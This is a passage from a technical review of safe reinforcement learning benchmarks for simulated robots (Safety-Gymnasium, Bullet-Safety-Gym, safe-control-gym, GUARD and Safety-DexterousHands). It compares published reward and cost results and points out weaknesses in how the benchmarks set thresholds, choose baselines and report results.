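Each limit is half the highest speed that a PPO agent reached after training. Sources disagree on how long that agent trained. One version of the *Safe Velocity* page gives 1 million steps, and another gives 10 million. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) also gives 10 million, which is more consistent with the published scores. HalfCheetah's reward is roughly its forward speed summed over 1,000 steps, and in OmniSafe's results PPO earned about 6,900 after 10 million steps. That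 implies a speed of around 7 metres per second, half of which is 3.5, fairly close to the limit of 3.21.

Setting the limit this way practically guarantees that it will constrain the agent. PPO broke Ant's limit in about 94% of steps. But the limit reflects how fast one algorithm ran, not the speed at which a robot might hurt someone or damage itself. It also changes when the developers retrain the reference agent. Between v0 and v1, Swimmer's limit rose almost fivefold and Humanoid's fell by 40%, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

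### Camera input

Adding "Vision" to the name of a Safety-Gymnasium task gives the policy camera images. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Vision*, this works for every navigation task. The images can include the distance to each point as well as its colour.

Safety-Gymnasium also includes more visually detailed scenes, three of which move Goal, Button and Push to a construction site. In *BuildingButton*, machines replace the buttons, other robots replace the gremlins and risk areas replace the hazards. Level 1 has four of each, as in the plain version, so the two differ mostly in what the camera shows.

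In Race, one of the two driving tasks, the robot has to reach a goal without straying onto the grass or hitting objects by the road. At level 2, the robot starts far from the goal, and Safety-Gymnasium's *Race* states that the reward alone will not lead it along the best route, so the policy has to work out the route from what the robot sees. In FormulaOne, the other driving task, the robot starts at one of seven checkpoints on a racetrack and has to avoid barriers and fences, which are closer together around the checkpoints at level 2. Safety-Gymnasium's *FormulaOne* lists a cost for touching the walls even at level 0, where the other navigation tasks have no costs.

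None of the 54 environments in the Safety-Gymnasium study uses a camera, so anyone who works on the suite's camera-based tasks has to produce their own baseline results.

### The developers' study

The developers released the suite with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. Each algorithm has its own file, which makes the code easier to check, and the developers compared their versions line by line with widely used code where it existed. They tested the algorithms in 54 environments: 40 for navigation (five robots, four tasks, levels 1 and 2), six for velocity tasks and eight with several agents. The cost threshold was 25 throughout, and the main comparisons used at least three seeds.

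The table below gives results for five of the eight safe single-agent algorithms. The first number is reward as a fraction of PPO's reward, and the second is cost as a multiple of the threshold, so anything above 1 is a violation. RCPO is another Lagrangian method.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, velocity | 0.54 / 0.22 | 0.51 / 0.41 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.53 / 0.15 | 0.52 / 0.56 |
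| Humanoid, velocity | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.73 / 0.00 | 0.71 / 0.01 | 0.72 / 2.38 | 0.68 / 0.82 |
| Car, Goal 1 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.03 / 2.47 | 0.78 / 1.63 | 0.82 / 1.09 | 0.55 / 0.86 |
| Racecar, Goal 1 | 0.26 / 0.51 | −0.04 / 1.07 | 1.18 / 2.58 | 1.19 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.83 |
| Point, Push 1 | 0.98 / 1.33 | 0.35 / 0.35 | 2.22 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 1.00 | 5.30 / 0.94 |

On Ant's velocity task, these five algorithms earn between 51% and 55% of PPO's reward. The developers attribute this to the low randomness of the velocity tasks. Another, simpler reason is probably that speed determines both the reward and the cost. The best safe policy is therefore to run just below the limit all the time, and an algorithm that can learn to run at all can usually learn to run slower. Since the limit is half of PPO's top speed, a safe policy should earn about half of PPO's reward. Humanoid's scores are higher because it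 also earns a fixed reward for every step it stays upright.

The algorithms' scores differ somewhat more on Swimmer and Walker2d, but a gain of two percentage points over an old method on Ant is very weak evidence that a new method is better.

Navigation separates the algorithms, and most of them struggle with it. In the 20 navigation environments at level 1, the eight safe algorithms produced 160 average costs, of which only 73 met the threshold. In the velocity tasks, 44 of 48 met it, although the developers write that every safe algorithm did. Three of the four exceptions are small: TRPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah (25.23), and PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS on Swimmer (27.68 and 32.62). The fourth, TRPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid, averaged 59.85. OmniSafe reports almost the same average, 59.56, with a standard deviation of 117, so a few very bad runs or episodes probably raised the average.

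The developers also conclude that PPO-PID, with its extra control terms, is safer than plain PPO-Lagrangian because fewer of its training episodes went far over the threshold. In the final averages, however, PPO-Lagrangian met the threshold in 14 of the 20 level 1 navigation environments and PPO-PID in 9. A method can have fewer large violations during training and still settle slightly above the threshold, but the final averages matter more to someone choosing a policy to use.

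### Safe because it barely moves

The study's main table covers navigation only at level 1. The level 2 results are in an appendix, and some of them are much worse than their costs suggest. These are the results for Ant in Goal at level 2:

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 86.14 | 165.60 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.01 | 0.00 |
| PPO-PID | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.44 | 13.45 |
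| RCPO | 6.27 | 54.00 |
| CPO | 0.85 | 4.60 |
| PCPO | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| CUP | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| FOCOPS | 0.08 | 1.15 |

PPO-Lagrangian has a perfect safety record here, but its reward of 1.01 is only 1% of PPO's. With Safety Gym's default rewards, 1.01 is worth about a metre of progress towards the goal in an episode of 1,000 steps, so the policy is safe because it does almost nothing. The results for Doggo are even worse at this level. Seven of the eight safe algorithms had a cost of zero, but none of those seven earned a reward above 0.09, compared with 42.04 for PPO.

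A crude calculation shows that a safe agent can earn more reward than these algorithms did, even in such a crowded space. Suppose the robot runs the PPO policy in a random 15.1% of episodes and stands still in the rest. Standing still incurs no cost in Goal, because the robot always starts in a safe place and nothing there moves by itself. The average cost is then 0.151 × 165.6 = 25, which meets the threshold, and the average reward is 0.151 × 86.14 = 13. That is about three times the reward of TRPO-Lagrangian, the best of the algorithms that met the threshold.

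A limit on average cost permits this robot, but nobody would want it, because in about one episode in seven it would be as unsafe as PPO. It needs no safe learning, so a safe algorithm should earn more reward. For Ant at level 1, the same calculation gives a reward of 45, and none of the eight algorithms reached that, whether or not they met the cost threshold. For Point at level 1, it gives 13.7, which TRPO-Lagrangian beat with a reward of 18.99 at a cost of 22.87. The algorithms seem to have learned something about avoiding hazards with the simple Point robot, and much less with the legged Ant.

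OmniSafe's results for early-stopping methods support the same conclusion. On Point in Goal at level 2, a version of TRPO that ends the episode when the allowed cost runs out earned a reward of 8.62, while TRPO-Lagrangian earned 4.64 with a slightly higher cost. A real robot cannot always end the episode, because a walking machine or a moving car needs a safe way to stop first.

### A weak baseline makes safe algorithms look strong

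RCPO's score of 5.30 for Point in Push at level 1 means that it earned more than five times as much reward as PPO, which has no safety requirement. The raw rewards were 4.35 for RCPO and 0.82 for PPO. PPO had barely learned to push the box, so dividing by its reward inflates every other algorithm's score. Chirra and colleagues later trained Point agents to push the box with a looser threshold of 35, and their best PPO-Lagrangian run earned 6.00, so even RCPO's result was well short of what is possible.

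One such score can change a ranking. Across the 20 level 1 environments, RCPO averages 0.78 of PPO's reward and TRPO-Lagrangian averages 0.64. Without this environment, RCPO's average falls to 0.55, below TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.63. Dividing by PPO's reward makes environments comparable only where PPO has learned the task.

On the Circle task at level 1, Point earned rewards between 45 and 55 with PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, CUP and FOCOPS, and between 73 and 94 with the other five algorithms. Car's rewards split the same way, again by a factor of about two. It is hard to see why several safe agents would go around the circle almost twice as well as PPO, which can ignore the walls.

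Different episode lengths would explain it. Chirra and colleagues used 500-step episodes for this task, and their best PPO-Lagrangian run earned 45.26, in line with the lower group. The higher group would fit episodes of 1,000 steps. For other robots, the developers' table includes Circle costs as high as 831, which is impossible in 500 steps at a cost of 1 per step. If so, scores such as CPO's 1.69 on Point's Circle task compare a long episode with a short one and are not evidence of how well the algorithms perform.

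### The same algorithm in different code

Two programs that implement the same algorithm should give similar results. The developers checked this by comparing SafePO with the code that OpenAI released for its Safety Gym experiments and with a third library, RL-Safety-Algorithms. For CPO, a few of the results were as follows, again with reward relative to PPO first and cost relative to the threshold second:

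| Task | SafePO | OpenAI's code | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, velocity | 0.71 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.19 | 0.36 / 0.83 |
| Car, Goal 1 | 0.78 / 1.63 | 0.94 / 2.49 | 0.46 / 1.25 |
| Point, Goal 1 | 0.78 / 1.10 | 0.81 / 1.99 | 0.28 / 2.05 |
| Point, Button 1 | 0.12 / 1.61 | 0.70 / 3.01 | 0.03 / 3.25 |

On Humanoid, the three versions of CPO earned 71%, 5% and 36% of PPO's reward. The eight safe methods within SafePO differed far less, all earning between 64% and 73%. The 5% is a reward of about 460. Since Humanoid gives around 5 per step just for staying up, that agent kept to the speed limit but probably fell over within the first hundred steps.

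CPO's poor results in Safety Gym in 2019 may be partly due to OpenAI's implementation. In all four navigation tasks of this comparison, SafePO's version of CPO exceeded the threshold by much less than OpenAI's did. It still exceeded the threshold in all four, so the implementation doesn't explain the whole result.

SafePO does better than the other implementations on some measures and worse on others. Its TRPO-Lagrangian met the cost threshold in one of the four navigation tasks, while OpenAI's met it in three and RL-Safety-Algorithms' in all four. For Point in Goal, OpenAI's PPO-Lagrangian had both a higher reward than SafePO's (0.66 against 0.47) and a lower cost (0.77 against 1.50). The developers score each implementation by dividing its average reward by its average cost, and SafePO scores highest for every algorithm. But this ratio keeps rising as costs fall further below the threshold,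 which the CMDP does not require, and very low costs in the velocity tasks can offset violations in navigation.

OmniSafe is a larger library with an overlapping group of developers. Its page covers 20 algorithms on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 10 million training steps. Its results mostly match SafePO's on reward but match less well on cost. For Car in Button at level 1, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward in either library (0.11 in SafePO, 0.33 in OmniSafe), but its average cost was 11.87 in SafePO and 55.5 in OmniSafe, which makes it safe in the first table and unsafe in the second. OmniSafe's cost figure has a standard deviation of 90, so a handful of seeds is too few to tell which result is right.

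The unconstrained baseline also varies with the code. OmniSafe's developers compared their PPO with the one in Stable-Baselines3, a popular general-purpose library. On Swimmer, OmniSafe's PPO earned 113 and Stable-Baselines3's earned 274. The best safe score on Swimmer in the 2023 study was 0.91, from PPO-PID. That score would be 0.40 if measured against the Stable-Baselines3 PPO.

### Results since 2023

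Later papers use the same tasks but often change the conditions. Chirra and colleagues set the cost threshold at 40 for Goal, 35 for Push, and 0 for Circle and the velocity tasks. Their best PPO-Lagrangian run for Point in Goal earned a reward of 26.16 at a cost of 34. That is almost as much reward as the 26.32 that PPO earned in the 2023 study, where SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian earned 12.46. The higher reward does not necessarily mean that the algorithm improved, because a threshold of 40 is not far below the cost of 48 that PPO incurs without a safety constraint, and Chirra and colleagues reported the best of six seeds for this method instead of the average.

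Their own method learns the cost function from feedback on whether stretches of behaviour were safe, so it tests part of Ray and colleagues' conjecture about reusing safety requirements. They learned a cost function with Point and then used it to train Doggo on the same task. In Goal, Doggo earned a reward of 1.20 at a cost of 37 with the transferred cost function, and 1.45 at a cost of 41 with the true one. The learned cost function did carry over to a new body, but neither agent made much progress on the task, since PPO earns a reward of about 43 with Doggo. The feedback also came from a script with access to the true cost rather than from people.

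In 2025, Spoor and colleagues kept the threshold at 25, and their PPO-Lagrangian agents still tended to finish just above it. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark scores, has rough figures for 2026, but it is a secondary source and gives little detail about the experiments. Its *Navigation on Safety Gymnasium Button (test)* (2026) lists PPO-Lagrangian with a reward of 8.96 at a cost of 38, again for a threshold of 40. The method of Chirra and colleagues earned 2.01 at a cost of 4, which was far more cautious than the threshold required. Button evidently remains hard, as both rewards are well below the 26 or so that PPO earned with Point at level 1 in the 2023 study.

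Wizwand's *Safe Navigation on Safety Gymnasium* (2026) reports collision rates, which most papers on these tasks leave out. A PPO-Lagrangian agent had an average cost of 23.1, below the usual threshold of 25, but it collided in 52% of its 60 test episodes. A controller listed as Goal-PD, which judging by its name is a simple formula that steers towards the goal, reached the goal in all 20 of its episodes with an average cost of 3.15. If a formula that only steers towards the goal has such a low cost, the threshold of 25 was not binding in that set-up.

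## Bullet-Safety-Gym, safe-control-gym and GUARD: other engines, disturbances and robots

Safety-Gymnasium kept most of Safety Gym's design, but three other suites depart from it. Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) uses another physics engine and adds a drone. safe-control-gym (2021) gives the controller the robot's equations of motion and lets researchers disturb the robot. GUARD (2024) adds robot arms and hazards that chase the robot.

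### Bullet-Safety-Gym: a free engine and shorter episodes

Bullet-Safety-Gym uses PyBullet, a free engine, because MuJoCo was proprietary when Sven Gronauer started work on the suite at the Technical University of Munich. Gronauer (2022) notes in *Bullet-Safety-Gym* that DeepMind had since bought MuJoCo and announced that it would release the code.

The suite has four robots:

- **Ball** rolls on the floor, and the policy sets the force on it in two directions.
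- **Car** is a small four-wheeled racing car, and the policy sets its wheel speed and steering angle.
- **Drone** is a model of a real quadrotor, the AscTec Hummingbird, and the policy sets the speed of each of its four rotors.
- **Ant** is a four-legged walker much like Safety-Gymnasium's.

Ball is even simpler than Safety Gym's Point because it can change direction without turning first. Drone is the main addition, since none of Safety Gym's robots can fly. In tasks with obstacles, the robots sense them with simulated laser rays, whereas Safety Gym by default calculates its lidar readings from the objects' positions.

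Each robot can attempt four tasks, which makes 16 environments. Reach is Safety Gym's Goal task under another name. In Gather, the robot collects apples and avoids bombs. It gets no reward for moving closer to an apple and incurs a cost only when it touches a bomb. In Run, the robot runs along an avenue between two boundaries and incurs a cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit that depends on the robot.

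Circle is much like the Safety-Gymnasium task of the same name, with two boundaries that mark off a safe zone. Gronauer gives the cost rule in words. If the boundaries are the lines $x=-x_{\text{lim}}$ and $x=x_{\text{lim}}$, it amounts to

$$c_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |x_t|>x_{\text{lim}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $x_t$ is the robot's position along that axis at step $t$.

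Most episodes are shorter than Safety Gym's 1,000 steps, and the cost threshold depends on the task:

| Robot | Steps per episode | Threshold in Circle and Run | Threshold in Reach | Threshold in Gather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 250 | 25 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Car | 500 | 25 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Drone | 500 | 25 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Ant | 1,000 | 25 | 25 | 0.2 |

A threshold of 25 therefore lets Ball spend 10% of a Circle episode outside the boundaries, but Ant only 2.5%. In Gather, if each bomb adds 1 to the cost, the threshold of 0.2 allows one bomb in five episodes, which is closer to how people usually think about accidents.

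### Safe at the end of training

Gronauer evaluates only the finished policy and ignores the cost that the agent incurred during training. Ray and colleagues wanted the cost rate to capture that cost, but ignoring it makes sense for a developer who trains a policy in simulation and then moves it to a robot.

Gronauer compared TRPO, which ignores the cost, with four safe algorithms. Two are Lagrangian methods, TRPO-Lagrangian and PDO. The other two are CPO and PCPO, which first takes a step that improves the reward and then moves the policy back to the nearest one that should meet the threshold. These are some of the results, with reward relative to TRPO first and cost relative to the threshold second:

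| Environment | TRPO | CPO | PCPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Circle | 1.00 / 3.19 | 0.72 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
| Ant, Circle | 1.00 / 11.8 | 0.33 / 0.98 | 0.42 / 1.00 | 0.74 / 0.97 |
| Car, Gather | 1.00 / 4.78 | 0.40 / 0.82 | 0.51 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 1.35 |
| Car, Reach | 1.00 / 5.66 | 0.04 / 0.88 | 0.00 / 1.14 | 0.02 / 0.78 |
| Ant, Run | 1.00 / 38.9 | 0.52 / 0.98 | 0.60 / 0.98 | 0.63 / 0.61 |

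TRPO-Lagrangian had the best safe result in 10 of the 16 environments, including a couple of ties. CPO met the safety threshold in 13 environments, as many as TRPO-Lagrangian did, which was surprising because CPO had regularly exceeded the threshold in Safety Gym. Gronauer attributes the difference to the random variation in the agent's actions during training, which the new experiments gradually reduced and the Safety Gym experiments kept constant.

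That may be right, but the selection of results probably helped too. For each safe algorithm and environment, Gronauer tried nine combinations of settings with four seeds each, and reported the combination with the highest reward among those that met the threshold. The scores are therefore best cases out of 36 training runs. No combination worked well in every task, so using one default setting throughout would have led to many more violations. Gronauer therefore recommends that papers on new algorithms report results over a range of settings.

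One of those settings is how a Lagrangian method updates its multiplier. When Gronauer tested TRPO-Lagrangian, the cost oscillated more with the Adam optimiser, which SafePO uses, than with the plain update rule. But PDO had fewer violations with Adam, so the better choice seems to depend on the algorithm.

Reach with Car is the clearest failure. The best safe algorithm earned 4% of TRPO's reward, so it hardly moved towards the goals. If a parked car incurs no cost, running the TRPO policy in 18% of episodes and staying parked in the rest would meet the cost threshold and earn 18% of TRPO's reward.

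Run has the same weakness as Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks, which is that an agent can avoid most violations by slowing down. The TRPO policy for Ant had a cost of about 970 in 1,000 steps, so it broke a rule on nearly every step, most likely the speed limit.

Bullet-Safety-Gym has no difficulty levels. Its environments differ in difficulty mainly because Ant is harder to control than Ball, although users can change the number of obstacles and how they move. Gronauer no longer maintains the code, and the last change was in July 2023. The project's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, marks it as archived and refers users to Safety-Gymnasium and safe-control-gym. A version on PyPI's *Bullet-Safety-Gym* page works with a newer programming interface. The tasks are also still used through recorded datasets, which a later section covers.

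### safe-control-gym: a controller that knows the physics

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) aims to make it easier to compare reinforcement learning with older control methods, which usually derive a controller from a machine's equations of motion. Policies in Safety Gym are trained without these equations, which makes the two approaches hard to compare. *safe-control-gym* also runs on PyBullet, but it can provide the equations in symbolic form, so that software can differentiate them or use them for planning.

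The suite has three simulated systems. The cart-pole is a cart on a track with a pole hinged to it, and the controller pushes the cart to keep the pole upright. The 1D quadrotor moves only up and down, and the 2D quadrotor moves in a vertical plane. The equations for the 2D quadrotor are

$$\ddot x=\frac{\sin\theta\,(T_1+T_2)}{m},\qquad \ddot z=\frac{\cos\theta\,(T_1+T_2)}{m}-g,\qquad \ddot\theta=\frac{(T_2-T_1)\,\ell}{I_{yy}}.$$

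Here $x$ and $z$ are its horizontal and vertical positions, $\theta$ is its tilt, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the thrusts of its two pairs of motors. The constants are its mass $m$, gravity $g$, the motors' effective distance $\ell$ from the centre, and its resistance to rotation $I_{yy}$.

A controller with these equations can calculate, without any training, that the quadrotor will hover if it stays level and the total thrust is $mg$. PPO has to learn this by trial and error, which involves crashes. The equations help only as far as their constants are accurate. If the controller overestimates the quadrotor's mass by 50%, it sets the thrust to $1.5mg$, and the quadrotor accelerates upwards at $0.5g$.

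For each system there are two tasks. In stabilisation, the controller has to reach a fixed state and stay there, such as a hover at a given height. In trajectory tracking, it has to follow a moving target along a circle, a wave, a figure of eight or a square. The score in both penalises the distance from the target state and from a reference input:

$$J^Q=\tfrac12\sum_{i=0}^{L}(x_i-x_i^{\text{ref}})^{\top}Q\,(x_i-x_i^{\text{ref}})+\tfrac12\sum_{i=0}^{L-1}(u_i-u_i^{\text{ref}})^{\top}R\,(u_i-u_i^{\text{ref}}).$$

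Here $x_i$ is the whole state at step $i$ and $u_i$ is the input, the force or thrust. The matrices $Q$ and $R$ weight each kind of error. $J^Q$ measures how well the controller does the task, not how safe it is, although control engineers call it a cost. The reinforcement learning agents receive its negative as their reward.

### Constraints at every step, and disturbances

Safety enters through constraints of the form

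$$c^j(x_i,u_i)\le 0\quad\text{for every step } i.$$

A constraint can apply to the state (such as a maximum tilt or a wall the quadrotor must not cross) or to the input (such as a maximum thrust). Safety Gym's costs depend only on the state of the robot and its surroundings. The constraints are also stricter than a threshold on the average cost, because they don't allow for 25 unsafe steps. The controller can read them as formulas before it acts, whereas a Safety Gym agent learns where the cost is by incurring it.

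The suite also reproduces some of what goes wrong with real machines. Researchers can:

- start each episode in a random state
- randomise the masses, the pole's length or the quadrotor's resistance to rotation
- add noise, a lasting offset or a sudden jolt to the controller's commands
- add the same kinds of error to its measurements
- push the robot with outside forces, such as wind or a second agent that learns to disturb it.

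Safety Gym randomises its layouts, but each robot's mass stays fixed and its motors follow the policy's commands. A policy that passes a Safety Gym test may therefore depend on the simulated robot's exact mass and motor response, and the standard results would not show this.

### What the equations are worth

Yuan and colleagues compared controllers from both traditions. One controller, GP-MPC, uses the equations to plan a short sequence of inputs, applies the first, and then plans again. It also learns from data how the real motion differs from what the equations predict. The researchers deliberately gave GP-MPC a model whose parameters were 150% too high, and compared it with PPO and SAC, another common reinforcement learning algorithm, neither of which had a model.

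The two learning algorithms needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match untrained GP-MPC. GP-MPC needed at most a tenth of their data to reach its own best performance. All three eventually performed about equally well on the cart-pole. On the quadrotor's tracking task, PPO matched GP-MPC but needed much more data.

Yuan and colleagues describe this as an advantage of "orders of magnitude", which somewhat overstates a factor of ten "or less", and they acknowledge that it comes largely from starting with a reasonable model. They also did not fully tune the algorithms, and note that PPO learns more steadily with larger batches. The result is still informative because GP-MPC, despite a badly wrong model, followed almost the same path as a standard controller with the correct parameters.

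The safety results are less one-sided. Yuan and colleagues added a safety layer to PPO. The layer checks each action the policy proposes and, if the action seems likely to break a constraint, changes it as little as possible. On the cart-pole, PPO with this layer eventually satisfied the constraints about as well as GP-MPC, but needed far more training examples. Plain PPO also improved, but didn't satisfy them as well. The researchers also gave the quadrotor a path that went outside the constraints, so it couldn't follow the path exactly without breaking them. GP-MPC found a compromise, while PPO with the safety layer struggled to balance the two goals.

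In the disturbance tests, training on one problem did not carry over well to another. An agent trained against disturbed inputs coped with noisy inputs but was less robust to a pole of the wrong length. PPO became more robust to the pole's length when the researchers varied it during training. Model-based methods suffered less from this kind of error, perhaps because even an inexact model helps a controller adapt to similar systems.

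### Simple robots and no levels

safe-control-gym offers all this only for very simple robots. The most complicated, a planar quadrotor, has a state of six numbers and two inputs, and it moves only in a vertical plane. Safety Gym's Doggo has twelve joints and feet that repeatedly strike and leave the ground, which would make its equations much harder to write down and plan with. safe-control-gym also has no lidar and no floor crowded with hazards, so the controller does not have to detect what is around it. GP-MPC's success on the planar quadrotor is therefore weak evidence about how it would perform on legged robots or in navigation.

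safe-control-gym has no preset difficulty levels. Researchers make a task harder with stronger disturbances, a less accurate model or tighter constraints, and can share their settings as a configuration file. This is flexible, but two papers that use "the quadrotor task" may have used very different versions.

safe-control-gym outlived Bullet-Safety-Gym. A record from 1 May 2025 in Ecosyste.ms' *safe-control-gym* gives it 712 stars, a rough measure of interest on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a latest change that was apparently made that same day. Bullet-Safety-Gym had 62 stars in August 2024. A University of Toronto thesis, *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, used safe-control-gym to compare learning methods on constraints, robustness and transfer, and a later section covers its use with physical robots.

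### GUARD: arms, drones and ghosts

GUARD returns to MuJoCo, extending Safety Gym's code and using its hazards. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *GUARD* that earlier suites had too few kinds of robot and danger. Their ready-made environments use nine robots: Safety Gym's Point, Swimmer, Ant, Walker, Humanoid, Hopper, a drone, and two robot arms with three and six joints. They give the total as eleven, presumably counting Car and Doggo.

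Some of these robots are easier to control than you might expect from their names. Walker has two legs, but its torso stays at a fixed height, so it cannot collapse. The drone's propellers cancel gravity when the policy outputs zero, so the policy never has to learn the thrust needed to hover, which the controllers in safe-control-gym calculate from the drone's mass.

GUARD has four tasks. In Goal, the robot moves to a goal location, as in Safety Gym, but the goals are in the air for robots that can reach them. In Push, the robot pushes a ball, which can roll away, unlike Safety Gym's box. In Chase, it follows targets that move away from it, and in Defense, it keeps moving targets out of a protected circle.

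GUARD has eight constraint options. Five come from Safety Gym: hazards, vases, pillars, wrong buttons and gremlins. The new ones are hazards that float in the air, ghosts, and floating ghosts. A ghost is a dangerous area that moves towards the robot. If $d_{\text{origin}}$ and $d_{\text{robot}}$ are the vectors from the ghost to the centre of the map and to the robot, its velocity is

$$v=\begin{cases}v_0\,d_{\text{origin}} & \text{if } \lVert d_{\text{origin}}\rVert>r_0\\ v_1\,d_{\text{robot}} & \text{if } \lVert d_{\text{origin}}\rVert\le r_0 \text{ and } \lVert d_{\text{robot}}\rVert>r_1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

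The ghost returns to the centre if it moves beyond a radius $r_0$. Otherwise it follows the robot and stops within a distance $r_1$ of it. Users set both distances and the speeds $v_0$ and $v_1$ to control how aggressively it pursues the robot. A Safety Gym gremlin follows a fixed path, so a robot can avoid it by staying away, but a ghost will approach even a robot that stands still.

### State-wise constraints and a threshold of zero

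A state-wise constraint, like those in safe-control-gym, limits the cost at every step rather than on average over an episode. GUARD still formally uses the CMDP, which limits the expected total cost, but Zhao and colleagues set that limit to zero. Since the cost is never negative, its expected total can be zero only if practically every step of every episode is safe, which makes the two kinds of constraint effectively the same.

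Three of the seven safe algorithms in GUARD treat individual states or actions separately. TRPO-FAC replaces the single Lagrange multiplier with a neural network that gives each state its own, so the penalty can be large next to a hazard and small in open space. The safety layer, which Yuan and colleagues also used, solves a small problem at each step:

$$a^{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_a\ \tfrac12\lVert a-a^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(s)^{\top}a+c_{\text{prev}}\le d.$$

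Here $a^{\text{ref}}$ is the policy's proposed action, $c_{\text{prev}}$ is the last cost, and $g(s)$ is a learned estimate of how the action will change the cost. For example, if the last cost was 0, the limit is 1, and each unit of throttle is expected to add 2, the layer cuts a proposed throttle of 1 to 0.5. The third method, USL, learns the future cost of each action and adjusts the action step by step to lower that cost.

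Zhao and colleagues ran 45 of their 72 environments, with two seeds each. These are results for Goal with eight hazards, with reward first and average episodic cost second:

| Algorithm | Point | Ant | Three-joint arm | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (ignores cost) | 26.2 / 7.5 | 59.4 / 8.0 | 19.9 / 23.9 | 19.6 / 1.7 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.5 / 2.5 | 35.0 / 2.8 | 6.1 / 2.1 | 17.5 / 1.0 |
| TRPO-FAC | 27.0 / 2.2 | 48.3 / 5.7 | 10.1 / 3.3 | 17.0 / 1.1 |
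| CPO | 25.9 / 3.2 | 60.2 / 8.1 | 16.3 / 22.1 | 18.4 / 1.0 |
| Safety layer | 19.1 / 3.5 | 24.1 / 46.0 | 4.2 / 0.5 | 11.0 / 0.2 |
| USL | 24.7 / 7.0 | 59.2 / 9.2 | 15.7 / 8.7 | 17.4 / 1.1 |

No safe algorithm reached zero cost with any of the nine robots, in tasks with either hazards or ghosts. All the algorithms are therefore unsafe by Ray and colleagues' rule, and the results show only how much reward each one gives up to reduce cost by a given amount. The environments are also fairly mild. With eight hazards, TRPO's cost in Goal was below 25 with every robot, so the usual threshold of 25 would not have constrained it.

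TRPO-Lagrangian cut the cost by about two thirds with both Point and Ant, but lost 41% of the reward with Ant. The threshold of zero may partly explain this loss, because the cost can't go below zero and so the plain update rule can never lower the multiplier. With Ant, TRPO-FAC kept more of the reward but removed less of the cost.

The safety layer had the lowest costs with the arm and the drone, but with Ant its cost was nearly six times that of TRPO. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the layer's assumption that cost changes linearly with the action, which is a poor description of a walking robot. They write in one place that methods of this type reduce cost better than the others, and in another that these methods are the least safe, which is possible because each statement is true of some robots.

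The paper's tables do not support Zhao and colleagues' claim that TRPO's cost increases significantly for every robot when ghosts replace hazards. The cost rose from 15.0 to 49.0 with the six-joint arm, but only from 9.81 to 9.88 with Walker, and it fell from 7.5 to 6.8 with Point. Two seeds are too few to draw strong conclusions from the small differences.

GUARD has no numbered difficulty levels. Its environments are named for their contents, as in *Goal_Ant_8Ghosts*. Each combination of task and robot comes in only two ready-made versions, one with eight hazards and one with eight ghosts, but users can change the number, size and type of dangers. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues planned to add more realistic robots, speed limits and tasks with more physical contact. GUARD does not seem to have displaced Safety-Gymnasium, which remained the more common choice for new algorithms in 2025 and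 2026.

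## Suites for robot hands, several agents and damaged robots

Most of the tasks so far involve one robot that has to get somewhere without hitting anything or going too fast. A single policy controls its whole body, which stays intact. Several smaller suites drop these simplifications and test robot hands, bodies that several policies control together, and robots that break down partway through training.

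### Throwing a ball with a restricted finger

Safety-DexterousHands, one part of Safety-Gymnasium, runs on Isaac Gym instead of MuJoCo. Isaac Gym is Nvidia's simulator for graphics processors and can simulate many copies of a task at once. The robots are two simulated Shadow Hands, which are humanlike hands with 24 joints each. The policy directly controls 20 joints in each hand, and the last joint of each finger follows the one before it.

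In the Hand Over task, the two hands face each other with their palms up, and their bases stay in place. A ball drops at a random spot near the right hand, which has to catch it and throw it to the left hand, because it cannot touch the left hand or roll the ball across. The policy receives 398 numbers at each step and outputs 40, whereas Point needs two outputs. In Hand Over Catch, both hands can also move and turn, which raises the number of outputs to 52.

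The reward at each step is

$$r_t=\exp\bigl(-0.2\,(\alpha\, d_{p,t}+d_{r,t})\bigr),$$

where $d_{p,t}$ is the distance between the ball and its target, $d_{r,t}$ is the difference in their orientation, and $\alpha$ sets how much distance matters relative to orientation. The reward approaches its maximum of 1 as the ball approaches the target.

The cost has nothing to do with the ball. It depends only on the forefinger, and there are two versions. In Safety Joint, the rule covers joint 4, which swings the finger from side to side and can normally move between −20° and 20°:

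$$c_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \theta_4\notin[-10^\circ,10^\circ]\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Safety Finger also constrains joints 2 and 3, which bend the finger and normally move between 0° and 90°. The cost is 1 if joint 2 or joint 3 leaves the range from 22.5° to 67.5°, or if joint 4 leaves the range from −10° to 10°. These limits leave each joint half of its normal range. If the angles were random and independent, the finger would be unsafe in half of all steps under Safety Joint and in seven eighths under Safety Finger. A straight or tightly curled forefinger is unsafe under Safety Finger, so the hand has to catch and throw with the finger half bent.

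A rule like this might make sense for a hand with a worn joint, but it covers few of the things that can go wrong when a robot handles objects. Dropping the ball or squeezing it too hard adds no cost. An engineer could also limit a joint's range in the motor controller, without any learning, although the impact of a ball might still push the finger too far. None of the 54 environments in the developers' study uses the hands, so it provides no baseline scores for them.

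### One body, several agents

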